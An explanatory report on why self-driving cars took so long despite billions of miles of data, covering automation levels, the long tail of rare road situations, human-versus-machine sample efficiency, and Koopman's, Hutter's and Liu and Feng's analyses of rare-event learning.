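# Self-driving cars, abundant data and rare road situations

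## What does the delay of self-driving cars have to do with data?

A self-driving car uses cameras, other sensors and software to do driving that a person would otherwise do. The name covers two different products: driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a human supervises and remains responsible, and robotaxis, which carry passengers with no human driver responsible for the driving. Tesla, the electric-car maker, sells driver assistance under the name Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and recently started a robotaxi service. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, leads the United States in paid driverless rides, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*.

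In late November 2026, Tesla's public counter passed 18 billion miles driven with Full Self-Driving switched on, as the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala reported in *टेस्ला एफएसडी की बड़ी छलांग*. Yet driverless service came years later than its developers had forecast. San Francisco has had fully autonomous Waymo rides only since 2022, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County*.

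Self-driving cars have been delayed despite billions of miles of driving data, and the usual explanation is that nearly all of those miles are alike. Driving software learns much of what it does from examples, but the situations that matter most for safety seldom occur, so a fleet can cover an enormous distance and still record few of them.

The 18 billion figure counts miles, which Tesla's cars report when the driver parks, not recorded video. Drivers were supposed to be supervising throughout, and the total includes miles driven on years of older software as well as the current version. Amar Ujala reports that about 7.17 billion of the miles were on city streets. Tesla could in principle record even more driving, since it says its manually driven cars cover over 30 billion miles a year in the United States.

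### The parts of a driving system

The industry's common vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard published by SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers. It divides the task of driving into steering, controlling speed, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning maneuvers, and making the car noticeable with lights, horn or signals, but doesn't include choosing the destination.

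Software engineers usually divide driving into four stages that run many times a second. For example, a car on a two-way street might come up behind a cyclist, with a delivery van parked further on. Perception turns camera images, and in many cars radar and laser measurements, into a description of the surroundings: a cyclist 20 meters ahead doing 12 miles an hour, a stationary van, a lane line. Prediction estimates what each road user will do over the next few seconds. The cyclist will probably swing out around the van but might stop behind it. Planning picks a path and a speed, which here means deciding whether to hang back or pass now. Control converts that plan into steering, throttle and braking, and corrects the car when it drifts.

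Machine learning means fitting a program's numerical settings to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Self-driving cars rely on it most for perception, since nobody has managed to write rules that pick a cyclist out of pixels in every light and posture. Engineers give a neural network many images with the cyclists already marked, and adjust the network until its marks match. Learning also suits prediction, because the recording of a drive shows what the cyclist did next and so provides the correct answer.

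Planning varies more from company to company. A planner may score candidate paths with hand-written penalties for discomfort, getting too close to other objects and breaking the law, or it may imitate recorded human driving, or mix the two. Control needs the least learning, because engineers know the physics of a car well enough to write the formulas. Some developers replace the separate stages with an end-to-end system, a single network trained to turn sensor data into a driving path.

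Rare situations can cause failures at any learned stage. A horse trailer lying on its side may look unlike almost anything in the perception network's training data. A car coming the wrong way up an off-ramp looks ordinary, but the software fails to predict its movement. When a police officer waves traffic through a red light, the software may detect the officer and predict every other car correctly but still plan the wrong action, because the right one breaks a rule that held in nearly every training example.

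### Levels and domains

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, according to how the work divides between software and person.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or intervenes for a moment | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road, supervises, remains the driver |
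| 3 | Does all the driving within set conditions | Need not watch, but must take over on request |
| 4 | Does all the driving within set conditions, and handles its own failures | Rides as a passenger |
| 5 | Does the same wherever a typical driver could | Rides as a passenger |

Level 2 and Level 4 matter most for this subject. *Levels of Automation*, from the carmakers' trade group Alliance for Automotive Innovation, gives traffic-jam assist on a freeway as an example of Level 2. It keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead, while the driver always watches the road and must be ready to take over without warning. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) does far more, including turns in cities, but the driver has the same duty. A Level 4 robotaxi has no driver to take over. If one of its computers fails in a traffic jam, the system itself must bring the car to a stable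 stop, perhaps on the shoulder.

A level of automation describes how driving is divided between the person and the system, and it is a poor measure of the system's skill. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, as SAE International points out, while a Level 3 system for open roads in bad weather is technically much harder to build. The two differ in their operational design domain, which is the set of places, roads, speeds, weather and hours that a system's makers designed it for. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the examples of a feature that works only in freeway traffic jams and another that works only in a particular neighborhood in good weather. A narrow domain doesn't always mean the technology is weak, because makers may also set limits for business reasons such as revenue or risk management, according to SAE International.

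Domains can also shrink. Waymo offered freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin until November 11, 2026. Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways that day, and the company suspended freeway rides in every market. Three Waymo cars had driven into a construction zone on November 5, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles conducting a traffic break, in which officers slow or hold back the traffic behind them.

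Level 4 allows human help from a distance. In remote assistance, a person answers a robotaxi's query or suggests a path when the software cannot resolve a situation. In one of SAE International's examples, the car stops at unannounced road construction, a remote worker supplies a path around it, and the software drives the car along that path. In another, the worker looks through the car's cameras and confirms that a large object in the lane is an empty bag. The software does all the driving in remote assistance. SAE International uses a separate term, remote driving, for cases where the remote person steers or brakes.

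### The long tail and sample efficiency

A traffic break is an example of the long tail, the many kinds of road situation that are each very rare but together occur often enough to matter. Suppose there are a thousand such kinds and a car meets each of them once in a million miles on average, so that a million miles of driving include about one traffic break. The car will still meet one kind or another every thousand miles on average, which for many drivers is about a month.

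Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. If a teenager can handle roundabouts after ten of them and a program needs ten thousand, the teenager is a thousand times more sample-efficient at this, even if the program ends up just as good.

The difference hardly matters for roundabouts, because a large fleet quickly drives through ten thousand of them. But at one traffic break per million miles, encountering ten thousand would take ten billion miles of driving. (All these numbers are made up to show the arithmetic; real frequencies and real learners are messier.) So a learner with poor sample efficiency can look excellent in common situations and still have too little experience of rare ones, and you can't tell this from its total miles.

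### Training, testing and proving

Developers use driving for three separate jobs, and a mile that is useful for one can be useless for another.

Training data changes the software. Its value depends on what was recorded, and anyone can supply it, including a human driver who never switched the system on. Developers can keep the interesting moments and discard the rest, so a training set covers far fewer miles than were driven to collect it. Basenor's *Tesla FSD Now 2x Safer Than Manual Driving Across 12B Miles*, a vendor's blog post and so weak evidence, relays two figures from Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy: 12 billion miles driven with the system, and more than 1,000 lifetimes of driving in the training data. If a lifetime is 13,000 miles a year for sixty years, 1,000 lifetimes come to about 0.8 billion miles, or 7% of the distance driven with the system. The training figure is only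 a lower bound, and Elluswamy published no breakdown.

Developers use test data to find faults in the driving software. They have to keep it out of training, because software trained on the test cases can pass them without being able to handle new ones. A good test set deliberately includes far more difficult situations, such as cyclists at night and badly marked roadworks, than a car would meet on real roads. Its pass rate therefore helps to compare versions of the software, but it cannot be read as a rate of crashes per mile.

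Miles that prove safety have to meet stricter conditions. The software must drive them with nobody at the wheel to take over, on the kinds of road where the service runs, and the developer may not choose which ones to count. Waymo had 271.3 million such miles through June 2026, but it describes its crash record as validation after the fact. It judges whether the software is ready through what it calls a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough to deploy. A practical reason for this order is that driverless miles accumulate only after someone has decided to let the cars run without drivers.

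The construction zone of November 5 shows that retraining the software, testing it and measuring how often it fails are separate tasks. Waymo could retrain the software on its recordings from that day, and hold back recordings of other roadworks to check whether the new version stays out of them. Neither step would establish how often the cars enter construction zones in service, because the cars would have to pass a great many zones to measure that. According to Kelety, California's regulator has said that the ban will last until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action, which requires evidence of safety rather than a larger training set.

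Tesla's published totals are easy to misread in the same way. The 18 billion supervised miles may be a rich source of training data, but they are weak evidence of how the cars would perform without a driver, because a driver may have stepped in at any critical moment. Amar Ujala notes that the counter does not separate out trips completed without intervention. Tesla separately counts robotaxi miles with no safety monitor in the car, and that total passed an estimated 6 million on November 24, 2026. On December 2 the company claimed 10 million autonomous robotaxi miles. Kothari found it unclear whether the larger figure included supervised rides or testing before the service opened, so the difference between the two totals cannot be assumed to show growth.

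### Three readings of the delay

People who look at this history come away with quite different lessons.

Some conclude that systems that need a lot of data stop improving on rare events. Current methods need many examples of each kind of thing, but rare situations provide few, so additional driving mostly adds more of what the software already handles. The long wait fits this account, as do the freeway incidents. The regulator told Kelety that similar incidents had occurred on May 18, nearly six months before, at a company with hundreds of millions of driverless miles. But the account is hard to reconcile with the driverless service that now exists in 15 American cities, by the Los Angeles Times' count, on streets where odd things happen daily.

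Others think that enough data works in the end, and that the delay was mainly the time it took to gather it. On this view, a big enough fleet can make up for poor sample efficiency. Waymo needed ten years for its first 10 million autonomous miles and one year for the next 10 million, as Kothari recounts, and by the company's own figures its cars now have a much lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers. But no observation could count against the claim if the required amount of data can rise whenever the fleet reaches it. When Tesla reached 10 billion supervised miles, the news site Electrek recalled that the company's chief executive, Elon Musk, had earlier indicated that 6 billion would be enough.

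On the remaining view, much of the credit belongs to restricted service areas, detailed maps, extra sensors, hand engineering and remote staff rather than to learning from data. The best evidence for this is the comparison between Tesla and Waymo. Tesla has far more driving data, but Waymo has some 45 times as many driverless miles (271.3 million by June, against Tesla's 6 million without a monitor in November). If the quantity of data decided the outcome, one would expect Tesla to be ahead. But the comparison is imperfect, because Tesla began its robotaxi rides only in 2025, with 10 to 12 cars and supervision on board. Kothari cites a tracking site that now counts more than 1,300. The restrictions may also have been needed for a safe start and then become less important as the learned parts improved.

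More than one of these explanations could be partly true, but they lead to different expectations. If learning has stalled, the cars should keep failing in rare situations at about the same rate, however many miles the fleet adds. If more data solves the problem, that rate should fall even when the service area, the sensors and the amount of human help stay the same. If the cars owe their success to restrictions and human help, they should do worse, or rely more on remote staff, once they leave the places their makers prepared.

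## How much practice does a human driver need?

Much of the case that driving software learns inefficiently rests on a comparison with teenagers. Its best-known advocate is Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer and former chief AI scientist at Meta who now chairs AMI Labs. In *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) asked why AI can write code and pass the bar exam but can't learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, as he says 17-year-olds can.

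Yann LeCun has argued for years that people learn to drive with far less practice than machines need, though his figures vary. In *Yann LeCun*, his chapter of the book *Architects of Intelligence*, he gave the human 15 hours and said a car that learns by reinforcement learning (trial and error, with a score for each outcome) would have to drive off cliffs 10,000 times before it learned not to. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives about 20 hours for a teenager, compared with millions or billions of labeled examples and millions of simulated trials for a machine. In a short essay, *Learning From Observation*, LeCun wrote that imitation learning, in which software copies recorded human behavior, takes hundreds of thousands of hours. In his *World Models* talk in Zurich in June 2026, he said self-driving car companies had "literally millions of hours"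 of training data. These figures are best read as rough orders of magnitude.

LeCun said in Zurich that with enough resources, one can probably build a machine for any single task, including driving, and he called robotaxis very heavily engineered. He uses "intelligence" to mean the ability to learn to drive in about 20 hours, so a robotaxi that drives well after millions of hours doesn't refute him. He thinks people can learn that quickly because they have a world model, an internal model of how things behave that lets them predict what an action will do before they take it. AMI Labs builds such models, which gives him a commercial interest in the argument, though he was already making it in 2022 at Meta.

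### Counting the hours

Twenty hours of practice is on the low side. According to *Summary of State Laws Addressing the Supervised Driving Requirement*, 48 American states and the District of Columbia required supervised practice as of March 2025. The usual minimum is 50 hours, typically with 10 of them at night. Iowa requires 20 hours before an intermediate license and 10 more before a full one, while Oregon requires 100 from anyone who skips driver education. Britain has no minimum, but learners there average 45 hours of lessons and 22 of private practice before they are ready for the test, according to licensing agency figures that the insurer Collingwood cites in *How Many Hours of Practice Do You Really Need*. None of these figures measures when a person became competent. The American ones are legal minimums, and a parent or other adult certifies that the learner has met them.

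In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Waymo models on 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. That is about 9,000 times as much as a person's 50 hours of practice. A person would need 51 years to drive that many hours, driving day and night.

The ratio depends heavily on what counts as the human's learning:

| Human experience counted | Hours | Waymo study's hours, as a multiple |
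|---|---|---|
| LeCun's teenager | 20 | 22,000 |
| Usual American minimum | 50 | 9,000 |
| British average before the test | 67 | 6,700 |
| The 50 hours plus five years of ordinary driving | about 2,200 | 200 |
| All waking life up to age 16 | about 80,000 | 6 |

(The fourth row assumes 13,000 miles a year at an average of 30 miles an hour. The last takes LeCun's own estimate of 16,000 waking hours in the first four years of life and adds 15 hours a day after that.)

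The estimate for the machine is no more certain. Baniodeh and colleagues studied how performance changes as data, models and computing power grow, not how small a dataset can yield a competent driver, so the true requirement could be lower. It could also be higher, because their models handled only prediction and planning. The models started from a clean record of where everyone was and how fast they were moving, so the estimate leaves out the data needed to train a network to detect cyclists, for example.

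### What a learner already knows

The last row of the table gives the main objection to LeCun's comparison. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, states it in machine learning terms. Developers often pretrain a network on a lot of general data and then fine-tune it on a small amount of specialized data. On this view, a human driver's thirty hours of practice are only the fine-tuning, after roughly two decades of pretraining.

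A sixteen-year-old's pretraining might include crossing thousands of streets and riding in the passenger seat for years. She can already recognize a cyclist from behind in the rain and judge whether a gap is closing, and she knows that a child may follow a ball into the road. She still has to learn the pedals, the mirrors, the rules and how wide the car is.

The essay's best evidence is a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues. They removed, one at a time, the cues that people rely on in a simple platform video game. They turned meaningful objects into plain blocks, added decoys, disguised which surfaces and ladders were usable, and rotated the whole game so that gravity pulled sideways. Several of these changes slowed players substantially. When they hid the main object cues all together, the time to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20, and people explored almost at random. Removing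 most of those cues hardly affected a reinforcement-learning program, tested on a smaller related game, because it had never used them.

In that game, prior knowledge made people about ten times faster. The full effect is probably larger, since even the confused players still knew how to see and how to steer a character around a space. The tenfold figure doesn't carry over to driving, but prior knowledge probably matters at least as much on a real street, which is full of familiar things.

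Some of the knowledge a driver relies on could be inherited, though Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, doubts that evolution supplied much of it directly. The human genome is about 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while the largest AI models take up terabytes. The genome is therefore too small to hold a ready-trained network. Patel thinks evolution more likely determined how the brain learns and what it finds rewarding, and that people still do the learning during their lives.

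Patel, a podcast host, nevertheless sides with LeCun, saying that even with sixteen years of physical intuition included, the teenager has needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times less data than Waymo and Tesla. He doesn't show the calculation, and it is hard to reproduce in hours. Since the teenager has had 80,000 waking hours, a gap that size would mean 80 million to 800 million hours of machine training data. Tesla's 18 billion supervised miles would come to about 600 million hours at 30 miles an hour, though Tesla may never have used most of them for training. The 1,000 lifetimes that Tesla claims for its training set come to some 26 million hours, or about 300 times the teenager's waking hours, while the data in the Waymo study comes to 6 times those hours.

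These multiples depend mainly on how much of childhood counts as practice for driving. One could argue that most of it has nothing to do with traffic. If only a few thousand of those 80,000 hours taught anything useful for driving, the multiples rise again and the machine looks wasteful. Patel argues similarly that because blind and deaf people are just as intelligent as everyone else, the volume of sights and sounds can't be what makes people smart. That is a fair point about general intelligence, but it is less relevant to driving, because people must be able to see to get a license.

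### The driver that 50 hours produces

LeCun's comparison also treats the teenager as a fully trained driver. Teenagers have the highest crash risk per mile of any age group, according to *Young driver licensing systems in the U.S.*, an older page from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). The page also says that young drivers tend to overestimate their abilities and underestimate danger. Regulators should not accept a robotaxi that drives only as well as a newly licensed sixteen-year-old.

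Lack of practice isn't the only reason for those crashes. IIHS's *Graduated licensing calculator* credits a ban on teenage passengers with fatal crash rates 21% lower among 15-to-17-year-old drivers than where the law allows two or more. A one-passenger limit lowers the rate by only 7%. Carrying passengers doesn't reduce a driver's experience, so some of these teenagers' excess risk comes from their age, and the raw crash rate overstates how much a new driver still has to learn.

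American states respond by letting new drivers loose gradually. They get a supervised stage, then an intermediate license with restrictions, then a full one. Idaho bars intermediate drivers from driving alone between sunset and sunrise, and many states ban teenage passengers at first. This amounts to an operational design domain for teenagers, one that widens as they gain experience. The rules seem to work: IIHS's *Strong graduated licensing laws maximize benefits* estimates that at least 10 states could cut fatal crashes in this age group by about half or more if they adopted the five strongest provisions. (Some of that gain presumably comes from teenagers driving less at dangerous times, which makes nobody more skilled.)

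If the standard is an experienced adult, the fourth row of the table is a better guide than the second. The five-year figure is a guess, but any reasonable guess lowers the ratio from thousands to hundreds.

A single learner also differs from a fleet. A teenager practices on one town's roads in one climate, and a gap in her skills endangers the people near one car. A robotaxi company copies the same learned settings into every vehicle, so a gap affects the whole fleet at once, and the software has to handle whatever any of the cars encounters. But the company needs its training hours only once. Teaching 9,000 teenagers takes 450,000 hours of practice, about as many as the Waymo study used, and teaching the next 9,000 takes the same number again.

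A fleet's abundant data makes poor sample efficiency tolerable but doesn't improve it. The fleet also needs a broader range of experience than any individual driver does, so some of the extra data goes toward that.

### Rare events in one driving life

Practice can't be the reason people cope with rare situations, because they get almost none. In a made-up world with a thousand kinds of odd event, each happening once in a million miles on average, a learner who drives for fifty hours at 30 miles an hour covers 1,500 miles and would meet one or two odd events before the test. If she then drives 13,000 miles a year for sixty years, she covers 780,000 miles. She would meet about 540 of the thousand kinds, most of them once or twice, and would never see the other 460.

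People rely instead on general understanding. Meta AI gives the example of a teenager who has never driven on snow but knows that snow is slippery and that the car may skid if he drives too aggressively. Similarly, a driver who has never heard of a traffic break sees a patrol car swinging slowly across all the lanes with its lights on and gathers that the officer wants everyone to stay behind. To understand this, she needs to know what police officers do, which she learned long before she started driving. Waymo's software had far more driving experience but still got a traffic break wrong on November 6.

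People also get these situations wrong, and lawmakers don't seem to think common sense is enough. Pennsylvania requires 5 hours of practice in bad weather and South Dakota 10, while North Dakota requires some winter driving and some driving on gravel or dirt. A driver can know that snow is slippery without knowing how long a particular car takes to stop on it. In Britain, learners can book the test without any set amount of practice. The Welsh Government says many learners meet road conditions they have no experience of, and attributes this to lack of practice. Crash statistics for teenagers are consistent with this, but they are weak evidence about rare events because they count strange situations together with ordinary left turns.

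### If the experience were equal

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whose work the LessWrong essay criticizes, replied in the comments with a better version of the comparison. He agrees that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of practice with Waymo's training data, because the teenager also has years of earlier experience. In his version, any general learning algorithm first spends the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then gets 30 hours in a real car. No known algorithm would drive like a person after this. Byrnes argues that if one existed, somebody would already have used it, because that would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have been doing.

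The essayist concedes that some algorithmic ideas are missing but suspects that small network size is a large part of the problem. Larger networks generally need less data to reach the same level. Tesla's current onboard computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for perhaps 32 billion of a network's adjustable settings, while the human brain has around 150 trillion synapses. The essayist guesses there is a 60% chance that a hugely enlarged version of an existing algorithm would learn to drive as well as a human from about two years of varied driving, which is less total experience than any sixteen-year-old has had. Such a network would need over a thousand times the memory that Tesla's cars have.

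Patel answers the argument from size with a formula that researchers fitted to language models. In it, one part of the error shrinks as the network grows and another shrinks with more data. An infinitely large network would remove only the first part, which would cut the data needed by a factor of about ten. If driving follows a similar formula, size alone can't close a gap of a factor of thousands. But the factor of ten applies to a network whose size and data were in balance to begin with. A car's network is small because it has to fit in the car, so it could gain more than that from growing.

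Only Byrnes's version of the claim holds up, and it is narrower than LeCun's slogan. The factor of 9,000 mostly reflects how well people reuse what they learned elsewhere, rather than how much they learn from each hour of driving. A teenager without that background might do as badly as Dubey's players did with the blank blocks. Some driving systems now use general knowledge from language models to try to supply part of that background. If the background is what matters, these systems should need much less driving data than earlier ones to handle a situation they have never encountered.

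## Why do rare situations demand so much data?

Two fleets can run into unfamiliar situations equally often and still need very different amounts of driving to get used to them. Suppose two worlds each produce one unfamiliar situation per 10,000 miles. The first has 100 kinds of unfamiliar situation, and a car meets each kind once per million miles on average. The second has 100,000 kinds, and a car meets each kind once per billion miles on average. At the start, an engineer who looked only at the failure rate couldn't tell the two worlds apart.

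Now suppose the developers can permanently fix a kind of situation after seeing it once. After 5 million miles, the fleet in either world has had about 500 unfamiliar encounters. In the first world, those encounters cover nearly all of the 100 kinds, so fixing them removes over 99% of the surprises. In the second, almost every encounter was with a different kind, so the developers have fixed about 500 of the 100,000 kinds and reduced surprises by about 0.5%.

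If there are m equally common kinds of rare situation, one encounter misses any given kind with probability 1 − 1/m. The chance that n encounters all miss it is (1 − 1/m)^n, which is very close to e^(−n/m). This is also the share of surprises that remain. In the first world n/m is 5, so 0.7% remain. In the second it is 0.005, so 99.5% remain. The average distance between surprises rises from 10,000 miles to about 1.5 million in the first world, but only to 10,050 in the second. Removing 99% of surprises takes 4.6 million miles in the first world and 4.6 billion in the second.

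The example is a scaled-down version of one in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, which Philip Koopman (2018) presented at a NASA workshop. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years. In his version, a fleet drives a billion test miles and meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles. The fleet sees each kind of surprise about ten times if there are 100 kinds, but if there are 100,000, it sees only 1% of them. Fixing that 1% raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

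### When some kinds are rarer than others

Some road situations are rarer than others. A deer on the road is unusual, a loose horse is rarer, and a horse trailer lying on its side is rarer still. Such frequencies are often described by a power law, in which the frequency of the k-th most common kind of situation is proportional to k^(−a). With a = 2, the second kind occurs a quarter as often as the first, and the tenth a hundredth as often. The exponent a has to be above 1, because otherwise the frequencies of infinitely many kinds would add up to infinity.

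Marcus Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, worked out how quickly a learner improves in a world like this. Hutter, then at the AI company DeepMind, chose the simplest learner he could think of, one that only memorizes. It handles any kind it has met once and fails on every kind it hasn't. A rough version of his derivation goes like this:

1. After n encounters, the learner has probably met every kind whose frequency is well above 1/n, and few of those well below it.
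2. The frequency k^(−a) drops to 1/n at rank k = n^(1/a), so the learner knows roughly the first n^(1/a) kinds.
3. The frequencies of all kinds beyond some rank K add up to about K^(1−a), ignoring a constant. Putting in K = n^(1/a) gives an unseen share of n^(−(1−1/a)).

With a = 2 the unseen share falls as one over the square root of n, so a hundredfold cut in surprises takes 10,000 times the data. Other exponents give very different bills:

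| Exponent a | Unseen share falls as | Data for a tenfold cut | Data for a hundredfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | n^(−2/3) | 32 times | 1,000 times |
| 2 | n^(−1/2) | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 1.5 | n^(−1/3) | 1,000 times | 1 million times |
| 1.1 | n^(−1/11) | 100 billion times | 10 billion trillion times |

At any point, most of the remaining failures come from kinds of situation about as rare as one in n. Failures in common situations are eliminated early, so progress looks fast at first, then slows as the remaining situations get rarer. If a is 2 and a fleet achieves its first hundredfold cut in failures in a year, the next hundredfold cut will take about 10,000 years unless the fleet grows.

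How much of this carries over to roads is uncertain. Hutter calls his model "totally unrealistic" as a picture of deep learning, though he thinks it captures a true reason why error falls as a power of the amount of data. The result is also very sensitive to a, and Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his own slide. If the list of possible situations is finite, error eventually falls faster than a power law. Hutter tried his learner on the first 20,469 words of a book, in which more than half of the distinct words appear only once. The error followed a power law for a while, then fell faster because the book ran out of new words. A fleet may also run out of new situations, but it might have to drive an impractical distance first.

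### The curse of rarity

So far, this report has assumed that a car can learn to handle a kind of situation from a single sighting. Henry Liu and Shuo Feng, then both at the University of Michigan, argued in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) that rare events are hard to learn from even when the fleet has recorded them. They called this problem the curse of rarity.

A neural network learns in small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of recorded samples and works out how the network's settings should change to do better on each one. It then applies the average of these corrections. Suppose only a share p of the samples are safety-critical, say one in a million. The other samples still produce corrections, in many different directions. Liu and Feng assume that these cancel out in the long run, so that the true average comes entirely from the critical samples.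 But in any actual batch they cancel only partly, which leaves noise in the average.

Liu and Feng compare this ordinary average with a filtered one, which keeps the corrections from critical samples and counts all the others as zero. Both give the correct value on average, but the variance of the ordinary one, meaning how much it changes from batch to batch, can be larger by a factor of 1/p. If p is one in a million, ordinary training would need about a million times as many samples for an equally steady estimate.

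To prove this, let Y be one sample's correction to one setting, and let μ be its true average. The variance of Y is E[Y²] − μ², where E is the average over all samples. Assume that a correction's size is independent of whether its sample is critical. Then critical samples contribute a share p of E[Y²], so the filtered version has variance pE[Y²] − μ², which is at most p times the variance of the ordinary version.

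Even a perfect filter can't make critical events more common. As they get rarer, the true average μ shrinks along with p, so the signal gets weaker. On the same assumptions, if critical events become half as common, finding the right correction with the same relative accuracy takes twice as much driving with a perfect filter and four times as much without one.

The independence assumption is the weak point. Liu and Feng say it holds roughly at the beginning of training, when the network's settings are random. Once the network has mastered ordinary driving, ordinary samples produce tiny corrections while the rare events it still gets wrong produce large ones, so the advantage of filtering drops below 1/p. The assumption that ordinary samples cancel out is least plausible at the beginning, because a new network has nearly everything to learn from ordinary driving. A network learning to drive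 therefore seems unlikely to satisfy both assumptions at once. They fit better in Liu and Feng's own example, where a program learns to steer simulated cars into provoking the car under test and uneventful driving teaches it nothing. So 1/p is a warning about how bad the noise can get, not a measured penalty.

The later journal version, *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), keeps the theorem but writes the factor as 10^r, where r is the rarity measured in powers of ten. An event with a share of one in a million has r = 6. The new wording, that variance could grow "exponentially" with rarity, therefore describes the same factor of 1/p. The paper adds that this growth depends on the filtered estimate's variance not shrinking as events get rarer. As the paper defines that estimate, though, its variance normally would shrink, because more of its terms are zero. Rarity still does damage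 by lowering the ratio of signal to noise, as the 2022 version points out.

Liu and Feng also claim in the journal version that the shape of the distribution, long-tailed or not, is "not essential". That is right for the noise in training, because the formula depends only on the total share p. But the two worlds at the start of this section have the same p, and one needs a thousand times as much driving as the other. Noise in the training signal and a huge number of kinds of rare situation are separate problems, and a developer can have both.

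### Picking out the critical events

Training mostly on critical events could help, and companies do search their recordings for them, but someone first has to decide which events count. Liu and Feng point out that the training data must include near misses, in which the car avoided a crash, as well as crashes. A recording of a crash may also begin with uneventful driving that belongs with the ordinary samples. The right selection also depends on what the network is for. A badly lit pedestrian on the sidewalk, for example, may be critical for training perception but irrelevant to planning.

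Near misses give developers more to work with than crashes do. In simulated testing, they are a thousand times more common, Liu says in University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars*. But as the software improves, it fails less often, so developers have fewer failures to learn from when improving it further. In perception, the ratio of common to rare examples often exceeds a million, according to Liu and Feng, while existing methods for rebalancing a dataset usually handle ratios below a thousand.

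Averaging errors across samples hurts performance on rare events even when the data has no noise. An error of 1,000 units on one sample in a million adds 0.001 to the average error, as much as an error of 0.001 on every sample, so training that minimizes the average gives both equal weight. A General Motors team in Israel faced this problem with an end-to-end system for highways, where most of the recorded driving is in a straight line. *Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system* (Glassner, Gispan and colleagues, 2019) explains that a system trained on average error would probably handle even curves and overtaking badly. The team instead trained on the hardest share of the samples and accepted somewhat worse performance in common situations.

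### Koopman's ceiling

Koopman used his two worlds to criticize "drive/fail/fix", his name for developing software by driving until something goes wrong, fixing it and driving on. In his blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he argued that this process might never make the cars acceptably safe if surprises have a heavy tail (another name for the long tail).

Human drivers go roughly 100 million miles per fatality. A car that meets one surprise every 10,000 miles could match that rate only if at most one surprise in 10,000 ended in a death. In the second world, 37% of the surprises would remain, or one every 27,000 miles, even after a billion miles of driving in which every surprise the car met was fixed flawlessly. To match human drivers, the car would still have to get through nearly all of the remaining surprises without a death, despite never having met them before.

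Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, says that for practical purposes there are infinitely many kinds of rare situations. His better reason is that ordinary things combine. Take a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign around to "slow". Any decent training set contains people, poles and stop signs. But two hundred such everyday things make 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million triples. Most of these combinations don't change what a driver should do, so these totals are a poor guide to how many kinds matter, but even a small fraction of them would make a long list.

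Koopman writes that retraining on a problem sometimes doesn't fix it, and he suspects that end-to-end systems are especially hard to correct. Liu describes a "seesaw problem", in which training fixes one failure, but another side of it or a completely new failure appears some time later. Both observations undermine the formulas' generous assumption that a fleet learns to handle a kind of situation after seeing it once, so real fleets could do worse than the formulas predict.

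Industry safety standards have a related weakness. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Koopman and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, argue that these standards concentrate on specifically identified hazards and assume a supervising human. They say that removing the driver greatly widens the range of safety concerns engineers must address. Like a training set, a list of hazards is incomplete, because people can't list hazards they haven't thought of.

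Koopman's argument is conditional, and the condition is difficult to check. He defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, and says any mistake not caused by faulty equipment must by definition involve one. Every robotaxi mishap without an equipment fault is then an edge case, so mishaps can't show whether the tail is heavy or light. He makes a stronger case when he asks whether developers can catch enough edge cases for people to accept the remaining risk. He thinks that is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all, and he takes the companies' use of remote assistance as an admission that they can't do it by training alone. Remote assistance does show that the cars still need help with some situations, but not how fast that need is shrinking.

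### Treating many kinds as one

These counts treat each kind of situation as separate, but drivers respond to many kinds in the same way. Hutter's memorizing learner has to meet a sofa, a ladder and a dead deer in the lane separately, while a driver slows down for anything solid ahead. Suppose the 100,000 kinds in the second world fall into 100 groups of 1,000, and one response is right for everything in a group. A car then meets each group once per million miles, which makes the second world equivalent to the first. Five million miles would remove over 99% of the surprises, instead of 0.5%.

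I find this the most important objection to the pessimistic arithmetic, but it takes for granted that the learner has the right groups.

According to Hutter, his analysis nearly applies if someone sorts similar situations into fixed groups in advance, with each group treated as one kind. He thought it more plausible that a learner has to discover the groups from the data, in which case the rate of improvement could change.

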